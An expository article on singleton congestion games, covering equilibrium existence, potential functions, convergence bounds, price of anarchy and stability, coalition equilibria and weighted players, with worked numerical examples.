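# Singleton congestion games: equilibria and efficiency when each player uses one resource

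## What a singleton congestion game is

A singleton congestion game is a mathematical model of competition for shared resources, such as roads, computer servers, machines in a workshop or stretches of a stream where fish feed. Each player picks exactly one resource, and the cost of using it depends on how heavily the players load it. Players choose for themselves, and each wants its own cost to be low. Theorists study which outcomes of these choices are stable, and how much worse they are than the outcome a central planner would pick.

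Singleton congestion games are a special case of what are now called congestion games, which Rosenthal (1973) described in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*. In a congestion game, a strategy may combine several resources. For example, a driver's strategy might be a route of five road segments, and the driver's cost is the sum of the five delays. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. His proof uses a potential function, a number that depends on all the players' strategies and falls whenever a player lowers its own cost by switching strategies.

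In a singleton game, every strategy is a single resource, so two players' strategies cannot partly overlap. The players either use the same resource and face the same load, or use different resources and have no direct effect on each other. In a road network, by contrast, two drivers can share a bridge and then take different roads, so when one changes route, only some of the other's delays may change.

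The restriction also makes a game shorter to describe. With ten resources, a player in a singleton game has at most ten strategies, while a player in a general congestion game can have up to 1,023, one for each nonempty subset of the resources. Ieong, McGrew and colleagues (2005) observe in *Fast and Compact* that when every player may use any resource, a table with one row per resource and one column per possible number of users describes the game completely.

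### Players, loads and equilibrium

A singleton congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set of resources. Each player has a menu, the set of resources it may choose from, and an assignment places each player on one resource from its menu. In the simplest version, each player adds one unit of load, so the load x_r on resource r is the number of players on it. Resource r has a cost function c_r, and each player on it incurs cost c_r(x_r).

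*A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* (Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz, 2014) illustrates these terms with a market for home internet. The resources are the providers, the players are the customers, and a customer's menu consists of the providers that serve the area. If a provider shares bandwidth b equally among x subscribers, a suitable cost is x/b, the inverse of the speed each subscriber gets. A customer who wants speed would therefore prefer a provider with bandwidth 100 and 50 subscribers (cost 0.5) to one with bandwidth 40 and 30 subscribers (cost 0.75), even though the second has fewer subscribers.

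A pure Nash equilibrium is an assignment from which no single player can lower its own cost by moving. For a player on resource r, and for every other resource s on that player's menu, this means

c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1).

The added 1 is the load that the player brings to the new resource. Because of it, players' costs need not be equal in equilibrium. Suppose three players share two servers whose cost equals their load, with two players on the first and one on the second. The players on the first server each have a cost of 2, and the player on the second has a cost of 1. Neither player on the first server gains by moving, since the second server's cost would then rise to 2. "Pure" means that every player chooses one resource with certainty. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomize over resources and compare expected costs.

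A strong equilibrium also requires that no group of players can move together so that every member strictly gains. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz trace the study of such group moves to the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1959.

Most of the theory assumes nondecreasing cost functions, so extra load never lowers a resource's cost. Ieong and colleagues drop this assumption because a supplier may have economies of scale at one level of output and diseconomies at another. They show what can happen without it through an extreme example, in which an even number of players choose among resources whose cost is zero when the load is even and infinite when it is odd. The equilibria are exactly the assignments that put an even load on every resource. With ten players and three resources, there are already 21 ways to set the loads, and this number grows exponentially with the number of players and resources.

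### The choices that generate the variants

Five choices turn this basic game into the family that the literature studies.

**Weights.** Unweighted players each add one unit of load. Weighted players add different fixed amounts, as a lorry burdens a road more than a motorcycle does. The load on a resource is the total weight on it, so a player of weight w who considers moving to s would face the cost at load x_s + w. The function c(x) gives the cost per unit of weight. A heavy player therefore has a higher total cost than a light one on the same resource, but since its weight is fixed, it still chooses the resource where c would be lowest.

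**Costs.** The players on a resource may all have the same cost function, or costs may be player-specific, so that players on the same resource can have different costs at the same load. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, considers animals choosing where to feed. They may differ in their taste for the food in a patch or in the danger they attach to its predators, which makes their costs player-specific. They may also differ in how fast they eat, and so in how much each depletes the patch for the rest. This is a difference in weight, which measures the burden a player puts on others.

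**Menus.** In a symmetric game, all players have the same menu. (Milchtaich uses "symmetric" to mean that players have equal payoff functions, so theorems from different papers may use the word differently.) Different menus are in effect a special case of player-specific costs. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2016) puts every resource on every player's menu, but gives each player such a high cost on the resources it could not use before that it places no load there in equilibrium. When all players share the same costs, menus make a real difference, because a cost high enough to keep one player off a resource would keep everyone off it.

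Instead of placing its whole load on one resource, a splittable player has a demand of positive size and may divide it among the resources it is allowed to use, as a haulage firm spreads its lorries over several roads. It minimises its own total cost, which is the sum over resources of the amount it sends to each times that resource's cost per unit. Harks and Timmermans develop an algorithm using an intermediate version, in which players may split their demand only into packets of a fixed size.

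**Number of players.** Nonatomic players form a continuum, and each is too small to change the load on any resource. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026) gives the usual definition: players belong to populations, each with a total demand and its own set of strategies, and in equilibrium each population uses only its lowest-cost strategies. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz group players by the set of resources they can choose from, with a given mass of players for each possible set. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) gives every player its own characteristics, so an equilibrium is a partition of the space of players, with one part for each resource.

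Splittable and nonatomic players are easy to confuse because in both cases the load on a resource can take any value. They differ in whether they account for the congestion they cause. A splittable player, such as a firm that runs a fifth of the traffic on a road, considers how sending one more lorry will slow its others. A nonatomic player, such as a single driver in a continuum, ignores its own effect on congestion because that effect is negligible.

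The table gives the equilibrium condition for each kind of player. Here i labels the player, r is a resource the player uses, and s is any other resource the player could use.

| Variant | What one player controls | Condition for equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | one unit, on one resource | c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1) |
| Weighted | weight w_i, on one resource | c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + w_i) |
| Player-specific costs, unweighted | one unit, on one resource | c_i,r(x_r) ≤ c_i,s(x_s + 1) |
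| Splittable | demand d_i, divided at will | no other division of d_i lowers the player's own total cost |
| Nonatomic | a negligible amount | c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s) |

Most combinations make sense. For instance, the model of Harks and Timmermans has splittable players with player-specific costs and different demands and menus. A few combinations are redundant, because splitting a nonatomic player has no meaningful effect and only the total mass of each population matters.

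### Other names for the same game

Several fields arrived at this model separately. Network researchers speak of parallel links, where each user picks one of several direct connections between the same origin and destination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, study that version and remark that it is essentially a scheduling problem, with links as machines and traffic as jobs. The scheduling version assumes that all jobs on a machine finish together, which is realistic if the machine splits them into packets and serves these in turn. Bilò and Vinci (2022), in *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games*, call congestion games with single-resource strategies "load balancing games", and Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz use the term "resource selection games".

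Ecologists call the equilibrium the ideal free distribution, in which each animal settles in the habitat that suits it best given where the others are. Milchtaich cites a 1979 experiment in which six sticklebacks, fed from both ends of a tank, split on average in proportion to the food supplied at each end.

Harks and Timmermans convert competition between firms that sell in several markets into a splittable singleton game, where the markets are the resources and output is the load. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) does something similar for Colonel Blotto, a classic model of contests over battlefields. When each player has a single unit of force, choosing a battlefield amounts to choosing a resource with player-specific payoffs.

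### Measuring the loss

A social cost measures the quality of an assignment as a single number, and two such measures are standard. The total cost is the sum over resources of load times cost, Σ x_r c_r(x_r), which equals the weighted sum of the players' costs. The makespan is the largest completion time on any machine, where completion time is load divided by speed. Minimising the total cost may leave a few players with high costs in order to lower the costs of the rest, whereas the makespan depends only on the machine that finishes last.

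The price of anarchy is the ratio of the social cost of the worst equilibrium to that of the best assignment. For a class of games, it is the largest such ratio that any game in the class can reach. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed it as the "coordination ratio", to measure the harm done by a lack of coordination. Computer scientists already had similar ratios for a lack of information and for limited computing power. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, credit the present name to a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou. The value depends on how social cost is defined and on the kind of equilibrium considered. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou let players randomise, so their figures do not necessarily apply to pure equilibria.

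The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, justify it by imagining a planner who can propose a solution but cannot enforce it. The best equilibrium is the best solution the planner can propose that no player will want to abandon.

The two ratios can differ widely, as an example from Roughgarden and Tardos shows. In this singleton game, ten players each choose one of two links, which have fixed prices of 10 and 1.1. The users of a link split its price equally, so each user's cost falls as load rises. If all ten choose the cheaper link, the total cost is 1.1 and no player wants to switch. If all ten choose the expensive link, each pays 1. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would pay 1.1. The total cost is then 10, so the price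 of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 10/1.1, or about 9.

### Two games to solve

**Game 1** has a total load of 4 and two resources. Resource A has cost x when its load is x, and resource B has cost 4 at every load. If x units go to A and 4 − x to B, the total cost is

x · x + 4(4 − x) = x² − 4x + 16 = (x − 2)² + 12.

The square is never negative and is zero at x = 2, so the best split is 2 and 2, with a total cost of 12. The players' costs are unequal under this split, since each unit on A costs 2 and each unit on B costs 4.

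The game is a scaled-up version of one that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920, which Roughgarden and Tardos present with one unit of traffic and costs x and 1. Making it four times larger multiplies all total costs by 16 without changing their ratios, and allows different kinds of players. The load of 4 may belong to four unweighted players, two splittable players with 2 units each, or a continuum of players. All three can split the load into 2 and 2, so they have the same optimum, but their equilibria differ.

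**Game 2** has three identical machines, each with cost equal to its load, and eight jobs of sizes 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each job is a weighted player that may go to any machine, and the social cost is the makespan. Finding the best assignment is hard in general because, as Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note, it contains the partition problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. They also use two simple lower bounds, which are enough to identify a best assignment in this game. The makespan is at least the size of the largest job, here 3, and at least the average load per machine, here 12/3 = 4. If two machines each take one job of size 3 and one of size 1, and the third takes the four remaining jobs, every machine has load 4, so no assignment has a smaller makespan.

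## Unweighted players: potential, convergence and coalitions

Rosenthal's potential function, which guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists, takes a simple form when every player adds one unit of load to a single resource and all players there face the same cost. For an assignment that puts load x_r on each resource r, the potential is

Φ = Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(x_r)].

If the players arrive one at a time and each incurs the cost of its resource at the moment it arrives, Φ is the sum of these costs. It usually differs from the total cost, in which every player incurs the cost of its resource at the final load.

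Now let one player move from resource r to resource s. The sum for r loses its last term, c_r(x_r), and the sum for s gains the term c_s(x_s + 1). Nothing else changes, so

change in Φ = c_s(x_s + 1) − c_r(x_r).

The right-hand side is also the mover's new cost minus its old one, so an improving move lowers Φ by exactly as much as it lowers the mover's cost. Since Φ falls with every improving move, no assignment can repeat. There are finitely many assignments, so every sequence of improving moves ends (the finite improvement property), and it can only end at a pure equilibrium. The argument holds even if extra load lowers costs, as it does for suppliers with economies of scale. It also holds with menus, since they only rule out some of the moves.

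In Game 1, resource A costs as much as its load and resource B always costs 4. Four unit players can split between them in five ways:

| Players on A | Players on B | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

In each of the last three rows, a player on B can lower its cost by moving to A. With three players on A, the last player on B pays 4 and would also pay 4 on A, so it has no reason to move. With all four on A, each pays 4 and would also pay 4 on B. The equilibria are therefore the two load patterns with potential 10. The best split, two and two, is not an equilibrium. A player who moves from B to A at that split saves 1 but adds 1 to the cost of each of the two players already on A, and the potential falls by the mover's saving alone.

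### Reading equilibria off the cost table

If costs are nondecreasing and all players have the same menu, an equilibrium can be found without simulating any moves. The costs form a table with one row per resource and one column per load, and a resource with three players has the first three entries of its row marked. The algorithm starts with nothing marked and repeatedly marks the smallest unmarked entry until n entries are marked, one for each player. Because costs never fall along a row, the next unmarked entry in a row is no larger than those after it.

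The result is an equilibrium. The last filled entry in row r is c_r(x_r), and the first empty entry in row s is c_s(x_s + 1). No filled entry is larger than an empty one, so c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1), which is the equilibrium condition.

Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*, proved that this method finds every equilibrium. In any equilibrium, a filled entry in row r is at most c_r(x_r), and an empty entry in row s is at least c_s(x_s + 1). The equilibrium condition requires c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1), so the filled entries are the n smallest. Without ties, there is exactly one equilibrium load pattern. In Game 1, which has a tie, the entries 1, 2 and 3 in A's row are filled first, and the fourth player can fill either the 4 in A's row or the first 4 in B's. One of the paper's examples has eight players and four resources. Its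 seven smallest entries are fixed and three entries tie for eighth place, so the game has exactly three equilibrium load patterns. Since Φ is the sum of the filled entries, every equilibrium has the lowest possible potential.

Placing players one at a time, each at the lowest available cost, may not reach an equilibrium if a resource's cost sometimes falls as its load rises. Suppose resource A costs 3 for one player and 1 each for two, while B costs 2 for one player and 4 each for two. The first player takes B and the second takes A. The first player can then lower its cost from 2 to 1 by moving to A.

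Gourvès, Monnot and colleagues, in *Congestion Games with Capacitated Resources*, give an algorithm that places players in blocks instead. At each step, it compares the costs of all the loads that the remaining players could bring any resource up to, picks the load with the lowest cost, and places enough players to reach it. In the example, it puts both players on A at once, which is an equilibrium. The algorithm works in general because, just before the last block was placed on a resource r, enough players remained to bring any other resource s to one more than its final load. Neither the players in the block nor those who would later join s had yet been placed. The algorithm chose the lowest-cost load available, so c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1).

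### How soon improving moves end

Players who choose for themselves will not follow an algorithm, so it matters how long they take to reach an equilibrium. The potential Φ guarantees that they reach one, but it gives a poor estimate of the time. If costs run into the millions and some moves save only 1, the players could take millions of steps to bring Φ to its minimum. Ieong and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the size of the costs. Their argument for n players and k resources goes as follows.

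1. Replace each of the nk entries in the cost table by its rank. The lowest cost becomes 1, the next distinct cost becomes 2, and so on. Equal costs share a rank, and no rank exceeds nk.
2. A player who considers a move compares just two entries, c_r(x_r) and c_s(x_s + 1). Ranking keeps their order, so the new game has the same improving moves and the same equilibria as the old one.
3. Compute Rosenthal's potential from the ranks. It is a sum of n entries, each of them at least 1 and at most nk, so it cannot exceed n²k.
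4. Every improving move lowers this potential by at least 1, because ranks are whole numbers. The moves therefore end within n²k steps.

Ten players with ten resources need at most 1,000 moves to reach an equilibrium, from any starting point and in any order, even if each player takes the first improvement it notices. Ieong and colleagues proved this for players with a common menu, but their proof also works when menus differ. For differing menus, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking obtain the same bound in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (2006) for best responses, where each player who moves picks its cheapest option. If all resources have the same cost function, there are at most n distinct costs, and the bound drops to n².

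The single-resource restriction matters in step 2. Suppose a driver compares a route with delays of 1 and 10 to a route with delays of 5 and 5. The second route is better, with a total delay of 10 instead of 11. But if we replace 1, 5 and 10 by their ranks 1, 2 and 3, both routes add up to 4, and the switch no longer counts as an improvement. Ieong and colleagues also show how slow improvement can be when a player may use several resources. Take a single player who can use any set of k resources, including none, where the resources have delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The player starts with all of them and could drop them all at once, but could also lower the total delay by 1 at a time, like a binary counter running down. With ten resources, that takes 1,023 moves. Best responses avoid this slow sequence, and with n players in games of this kind they end within n²k² + nk moves.

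Singleton games may never need as many as n²k moves. The worst case that Ieong and colleagues found for arbitrary improving moves takes on the order of n^1.5·k moves. For best responses, they built a game in which every sequence from a certain starting point takes on the order of min(nk, n²) moves. In that game, only the players on one resource want to move at any time, and a large group of them travels from resource to resource. They conjectured that best responses never take more than order nk moves, and remarked that a potential function is unlikely to prove it. A potential has to fall with every improving move, so it can hardly be used to distinguish best responses from other improving moves.

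The examples in which best responses converge slowly rely on costs that fall at some loads. With nondecreasing costs and a common menu, each player makes at most one best response, so n moves are enough to reach an equilibrium. A mover takes the lowest-cost empty entry in the table and leaves behind an entry with a higher cost, so the minimum cost among empty entries never falls. Later arrivals may raise the mover's cost, but only to a level that was the minimum when they arrived, so the mover can never do better by moving again.

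Typical games seem to converge much faster than the worst case. Ieong and colleagues generated a random cost table for 12 players and 6 resources and ran best responses from all 6,188 possible load patterns, using three rules for who moves next. Every run needed far fewer than nk = 72 moves, while the rank bound allows 864. In further experiments with other tables and sizes, the number of moves grew very slowly with the size of the game. They point out that random tables may not resemble the costs of real servers or roads.

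A stricter notion of equilibrium can take longer to reach. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's choice is still best when the others have some tiny chance of choosing any resource by mistake. This rules out one of the two equilibria in Game 1. If the three players on A might choose B by mistake, the player on B would expect a cost slightly below 4 on A and would move there. That leaves only the equilibrium with all four players on A, which has the higher total cost. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that improving moves can need exponentially many steps to reach a pure perfect equilibrium in general. For a class that includes singleton games with a common menu, it proves that best responses in a slightly perturbed version of the game reach one in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

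### Finding the cheapest equilibrium

Fast convergence does not guarantee a good equilibrium. According to Ieong and colleagues, in some games best responses lead to an equilibrium that costs on the order of nk times as much as the best assignment, unless the players happen to start in a low-cost equilibrium. A planner looking for the lowest-cost equilibrium may face exponentially many candidates.

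The method that Ieong and colleagues propose is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and combines the answers. Take an equilibrium and look at only some of the resources, with the players on them. This part is an equilibrium too. The converse fails, because two parts that are stable separately may not be stable together. Whether they are depends on two numbers for each part:

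- the exposed cost, which is the highest cost that any player in the part now pays;
- the vacant cost, which is the lowest cost that a newcomer to the part could get.

Two parts fit together exactly when neither part's exposed cost exceeds the other's vacant cost. In Game 1, three players on A have an exposed cost of 3 and a vacant cost of 4, and one player on B has an exposed cost and a vacant cost of 4. These parts fit, since 3 ≤ 4 and 4 ≤ 4. The two-and-two split fails because two players on A have a vacant cost of only 3, less than the 4 that players on B pay.

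The algorithm adds one resource at a time. For each number of players and each pair of limits on the exposed and vacant costs, it stores the lowest total cost of an equilibrium on the resources so far. The limits only need to take values from the cost table, so there are at most nk choices for each and about n³k³ stored numbers. To compute each number, the algorithm tries every number of players for the new resource and every pair of limits for the old ones, about n³k² combinations. The total running time is of order n⁶k⁵, which is polynomial but slow. For ten players and ten resources, the formula gives 10¹¹. Nondecreasing costs allow a faster greedy method. To minimise the highest cost of any player instead of the total, the algorithm can take the maximum of the costs on the new and old resources rather than their sum.

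Finding the cheapest equilibrium becomes NP-hard if its total cost must be at least some amount B. Ieong and colleagues show that this problem is as hard as the partition problem. They have in mind a contractor who has a budget for a set of projects and whose programmers can switch between them. The dynamic program no longer works because the best overall solution may need a part that is not the cheapest of its kind to keep the total from falling below B.

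Finding an equilibrium is much harder in general congestion games. Ackermann and colleagues recount that Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding any pure equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of problems where the task is to find a solution that no small change improves. Some of these games have starting points from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long. Ackermann and colleagues found such starting points even in road networks where all players travel between the same two places, although a flow algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly there. In another class of games, each player chooses a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop. Best responses end quickly in these games, as they do in singleton games, but finding the lowest-cost equilibrium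 is NP-hard.

Capacity limits show a similar contrast. Gourvès and colleagues give each resource a maximum number of users and a priority order, and a player who does not get in has an infinite cost. Singleton games keep the finite improvement property, and the moves end within order n⁴k steps. With larger strategies, even a game with two players and three resources may lack a pure equilibrium. In their example, each player chooses either resource x or the pair y and z, and x and z can each take only one user. The first player has priority everywhere, and y costs 3 for a single user but nothing when shared. The first player always does better by matching the second player's choice, while the second always does better by choosing differently.

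### Groups of players

In singleton games with common nondecreasing costs, every pure equilibrium is also a strong equilibrium, so no group can move in a way that benefits all its members. Holzman and Law-Yone observed this in 1997, according to *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2006).

To prove it, start from a pure equilibrium with loads x_r and let any group of players move, so that the loads become y_r. There are two cases.

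*Some load rises.* If y_s > x_s for some resource s, then at least one member of the group has moved to s from another resource r. This member's cost was c_r(x_r) and is now c_s(y_s). Since costs are nondecreasing, c_s(y_s) ≥ c_s(x_s + 1), and the equilibrium condition gives c_s(x_s + 1) ≥ c_r(x_r). So this member has not gained.

*If no load rises*, none falls either, because the number of players is fixed, so every resource costs the same as before. Players outside the group have not moved, so each resource also holds as many group members as before. The members have only exchanged places, so their total cost is unchanged and they cannot all have gained.

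The proof holds even if players have different menus. The second case requires common costs, because two players with different cost functions might both gain from swapping resources.

Nondecreasing costs are essential too. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give an example with two players and two resources, priced at 2 and 1, whose users split the price. If both players are on the expensive resource, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone, but if they move together each pays 0.5. When costs fall with load, a strong equilibrium still exists, though not every equilibrium is strong. A greedy procedure finds one. It calculates what each resource would cost if every remaining player who can use it did so, picks the resource where this cost is lowest, assigns all the players who can use it, and repeats with the rest. The first players placed get the lowest cost possible in the whole game,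 so they will not join any deviation. Given that they stay, the same argument applies to each later group in turn.

The guarantee for nondecreasing costs also depends on what groups can do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find that if groups can draw lots and compare expected costs, even games with two players and two strategies may have no stable outcome. Neither equilibrium of Game 1 is stable against such groups. If all four players are on A, they can send two players chosen at random to B, and each then expects to pay 3 instead of 4. If three are on A and one is on B, the four can weight the lottery so that the three expect to pay 2.9 instead of 3 and the fourth expects to pay 3.3 instead of 4.

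### Groups whose members may merely not lose

Colleagues or friends may be willing to move without gaining anything themselves if this helps another member of their group. An outcome is a *super strong equilibrium* if no group can move in a way that helps at least one member and harms none. Feldman and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*, show that such an equilibrium may not exist. Take the earlier game with three players and two servers whose cost equals their load. In every equilibrium, two players share a server. If one of them moves to the other server, its cost stays at 2, but the cost of the player it leaves behind falls from 2 to 1. The game therefore has no super strong equilibrium.

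Feldman and Tennenholtz show that a repeated game may have no strong equilibrium, even with two identical resources and deviations by only two players, both of whom must strictly gain. For example, two players who share a server can take turns moving away, so that each has a total cost of 3 instead of 4 over two rounds.

Their remedy is to limit which groups can act. In a *partition equilibrium*, the players belong to disjoint coalitions that are fixed in advance, and no coalition can move so that some member gains and none loses. Suppose players 1 and 2 form a coalition in the three-player game and player 3 is alone. If 1 and 3 share one server and 2 uses the other, the coalition has no move that helps one member without hurting the other. A partition equilibrium need not be a pure equilibrium, since a coalition will not make a move that helps one member and hurts another. For instance,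 if all four players of Game 1 form one coalition, the two-and-two split is a partition equilibrium, although a player on B would gain by moving to A.

Feldman and Tennenholtz proved that partition equilibria exist for identical resources with strictly increasing costs, for any two resources with strictly increasing costs, and for coalitions of at most two players. In 2013, Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate extended this to any set of resources with strictly increasing costs and a common menu, and showed that the partition equilibrium can also be a pure equilibrium. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya then asked how far the coalitions may overlap in *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (2019). The table shows when a stable assignment is certain to exist for players with a common menu and strictly increasing costs.

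| Coalitions that can act | Any resources | Two resources | Identical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint groups | yes | yes | yes |
| Nested groups, such as the units of an army | no | yes | yes |
| Runs of neighbours on a line | no | no | yes |
| Everyone within some distance of a central member | no | no | no |

The positive result for neighbours on a line has a simple proof. Suppose the players are assigned to the identical resources in order, starting again at the first resource after the last. Loads then differ by at most one, so this is a pure equilibrium. A coalition can exploit such an equilibrium only if it has at least two more members on some fuller resource than on some emptier one. No run of neighbours does, because assigning them in order makes their numbers on any two resources differ by at most one.

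The counterexample for nested groups needs 14,052 players and 2,001 resources. The players can act alone, in six coalitions of 2,342, or all together. In any pure equilibrium of this game, 1,000 resources are full, meaning that one more player would push their cost above the highest level that occurs in equilibrium, and the other 1,001 are one player short of full. Because all the players can move together, most of the full resources must be of one particular type. At least one of the six coalitions must then have 1,159 or more members on full resources of this type, including two on the same resource. That coalition could profit by rearranging its members unless it also had at least two members on each of 994 resources that are one player short. It would need 3,147 members for that, 805 more than it has.

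The guarantee is stronger when resources are identical, even if players have different menus. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, proved that for any division of the players into disjoint coalitions, some assignment is at once a pure equilibrium, a partition equilibrium and Pareto efficient (no change can help one player without hurting another). To find it, they take the assignments with the most even loads and, among these, choose one that spreads the members of each coalition as evenly as possible. They show directly that no coalition can improve on this assignment. Evenness is not a potential function, because a coalition can sometimes gain by a move that spreads its members less evenly.

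The coalitions must still be disjoint. Suppose there are two identical resources. Player 1 can use only the first, player 2 can use only the second, and player 3 can use either. Players 1 and 3 form one coalition, and players 2 and 3 form another. Player 3 always shares a resource and has the same cost on both. If it is on the first resource, its coalition with player 1 moves it to the second, because this lowers player 1's cost. Its coalition with player 2 then has the same reason to move it back.

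## Weighted players: existence and where it fails

Rosenthal's potential function adds up the costs that players incur as they arrive one at a time, and his proof treats the player who moves as the last arrival. This works with unit weights because the third player on a resource incurs c(3) whoever it is. With different weights, the order of arrival can change the sum. Suppose players of weight 1 and weight 2 share a resource that costs x² per unit of weight. If the light player arrives first, it incurs 1 · 1² = 1 and the heavy player then incurs 2 · 3² = 18, for a total of 19. If the heavy player arrives first, the total is 2 · 2² + 1 · 3² = 17. The same assignment thus has two sums, so the sum cannot serve as a potential function.

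Pure equilibria still exist when all players have the same nondecreasing cost functions, but the general proof compares lists of costs instead of sums. Rosenthal's method does work for one family of cost functions. Below, a player's cost is the cost per unit of weight on its resource, and its total cost is this cost times its weight.

### Affine costs keep an exact potential

The order of arrival does not matter if costs are affine, c_r(x) = a_r·x + b_r. A player of weight w who joins a load of L then has a total cost of w(a_r(L + w) + b_r). Over all arrivals, each player contributes a_r·w² + b_r·w on its own account, and each pair of players contributes a_r times the product of their weights, whichever of the two came first. The sum is therefore

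Φ = Σ_r [a_r(Σ w_i² + Σ w_i w_j) + b_r x_r],

where the first inner sum runs over the players on r and the second over the pairs of players on r. Since the order is irrelevant, a player of weight w who moves from r to s can count as the last arrival on both, so

change in Φ = w · [c_s(x_s + w) − c_r(x_r)].

This is exactly the change in the mover's total cost. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour prove this in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing* for machines with different speeds, where a_r is one divided by the speed and b_r is zero. Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues (2019) give the general affine version in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*. Both papers use 2Φ instead of Φ.

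For example, two players of weights 2 and 1 choose between two links. The left link costs 7x per unit and the right link costs 4x + 4.

| Heavy player | Light player | Heavy player's cost | Light player's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| right | right | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| left | right | 14 | 8 | 36 |
| right | left | 12 | 7 | 31 |

If both players are on the right link and the heavy player moves left, its cost falls from 16 to 14. Its total cost and Φ each fall by 4. The last two rows are equilibria.

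This potential also works when a strategy combines several resources, but few other cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in that setting. Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that with three or more players only two families of continuous functions guarantee one in every game: the affine functions, and the exponential functions a·e^(φx) + b that share the same φ. For the cost x³, they construct a game with six resources and players of weights 1, 2 and 1 that has no pure equilibrium. The fourth-power functions that engineers use for road delays don't guarantee one either. Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz (2018), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses*, report that if costs are polynomials of degree d, every game has an approximate equilibrium, an assignment from which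 no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of d. In some games, however, no assignment achieves a factor on the order of √d.

### Existence for all nondecreasing costs

If each player uses a single resource, the cost functions need no special form for a pure equilibrium to exist. Each resource's cost function only has to be nondecreasing and the same for all players, who may have different resources available. When the players' costs are sorted from highest to lowest, every improving move makes the list lexicographically smaller, meaning that the first entry that changes decreases.

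To see this, let a player of weight w move from resource r, where its cost was K, to resource s, where its cost is less than K.

- The players still on r had a cost of K. They now have a cost of at most K, because the load on r has fallen.
- The players already on s may have a higher cost than before, but it equals the mover's new cost, which is below K.
- Everyone else's cost is unchanged.

So the players with costs above K keep those costs, no other player's cost rises to K, and the mover's cost falls below K. The first entry that changes in the sorted list is therefore smaller than before. Every improving move makes the list lexicographically smaller, so no assignment can repeat. Weighted games with common nondecreasing costs therefore have the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of improving moves ends at a pure equilibrium.

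Even-Dar and colleagues apply the same dictionary order to the loads of machines rather than the costs of players. This works when each machine's cost is its load, but not for every nondecreasing cost function. In Game 1, resource A's cost equals its load and resource B's cost is always 4. Suppose two unit players are on each resource and one moves from B to A. The list of players' costs goes from 4, 4, 2, 2 to 4, 3, 3, 3, which is smaller. The list of resources' costs goes from 4, 2 to 4, 3, which is larger, because B still costs 4 after the player leaves.

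Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2012), in *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*, replace the list with a single number, the sum of all players' costs, each raised to a high power M. With a large enough M, the highest costs outweigh all the others. For the move just described, the sum rises from 12 to 13 with M = 1, from 40 to 43 with M = 2 and from 144 to 145 with M = 3, but it falls from 544 to 499 with M = 4. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, show that M is large enough for every move in a game if it exceeds ln(n) times the highest cost, divided by the smallest amount by which a cost can change. For Game 1 this bound is 4·ln(4), or about 5.5, so sixth powers are sufficient. Unlike the affine potential, the sum of powers does not measure how much the mover saves.

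The proof hardly uses the weights. It requires only that all players on a resource have the same cost and that this cost never falls when someone joins. The cost may even depend on which players are there. Harks and colleagues give the example of wireless terminals that choose among base stations. The amount of interference varies between pairs of terminals, and a station's cost is the total interference among its terminals. The common cost is essential, though, because Milchtaich found games with both weights and player-specific costs that have no pure equilibrium.

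### Groups of weighted players

Harks and colleagues proved that the argument extends to groups whose members all strictly gain from a joint move. Let K now be the highest cost of any member before the move. A resource's cost can rise only if some member moves there. That member's new cost is lower than its old one, which was at most K. So any resource whose cost rises still has a cost below K after the move.

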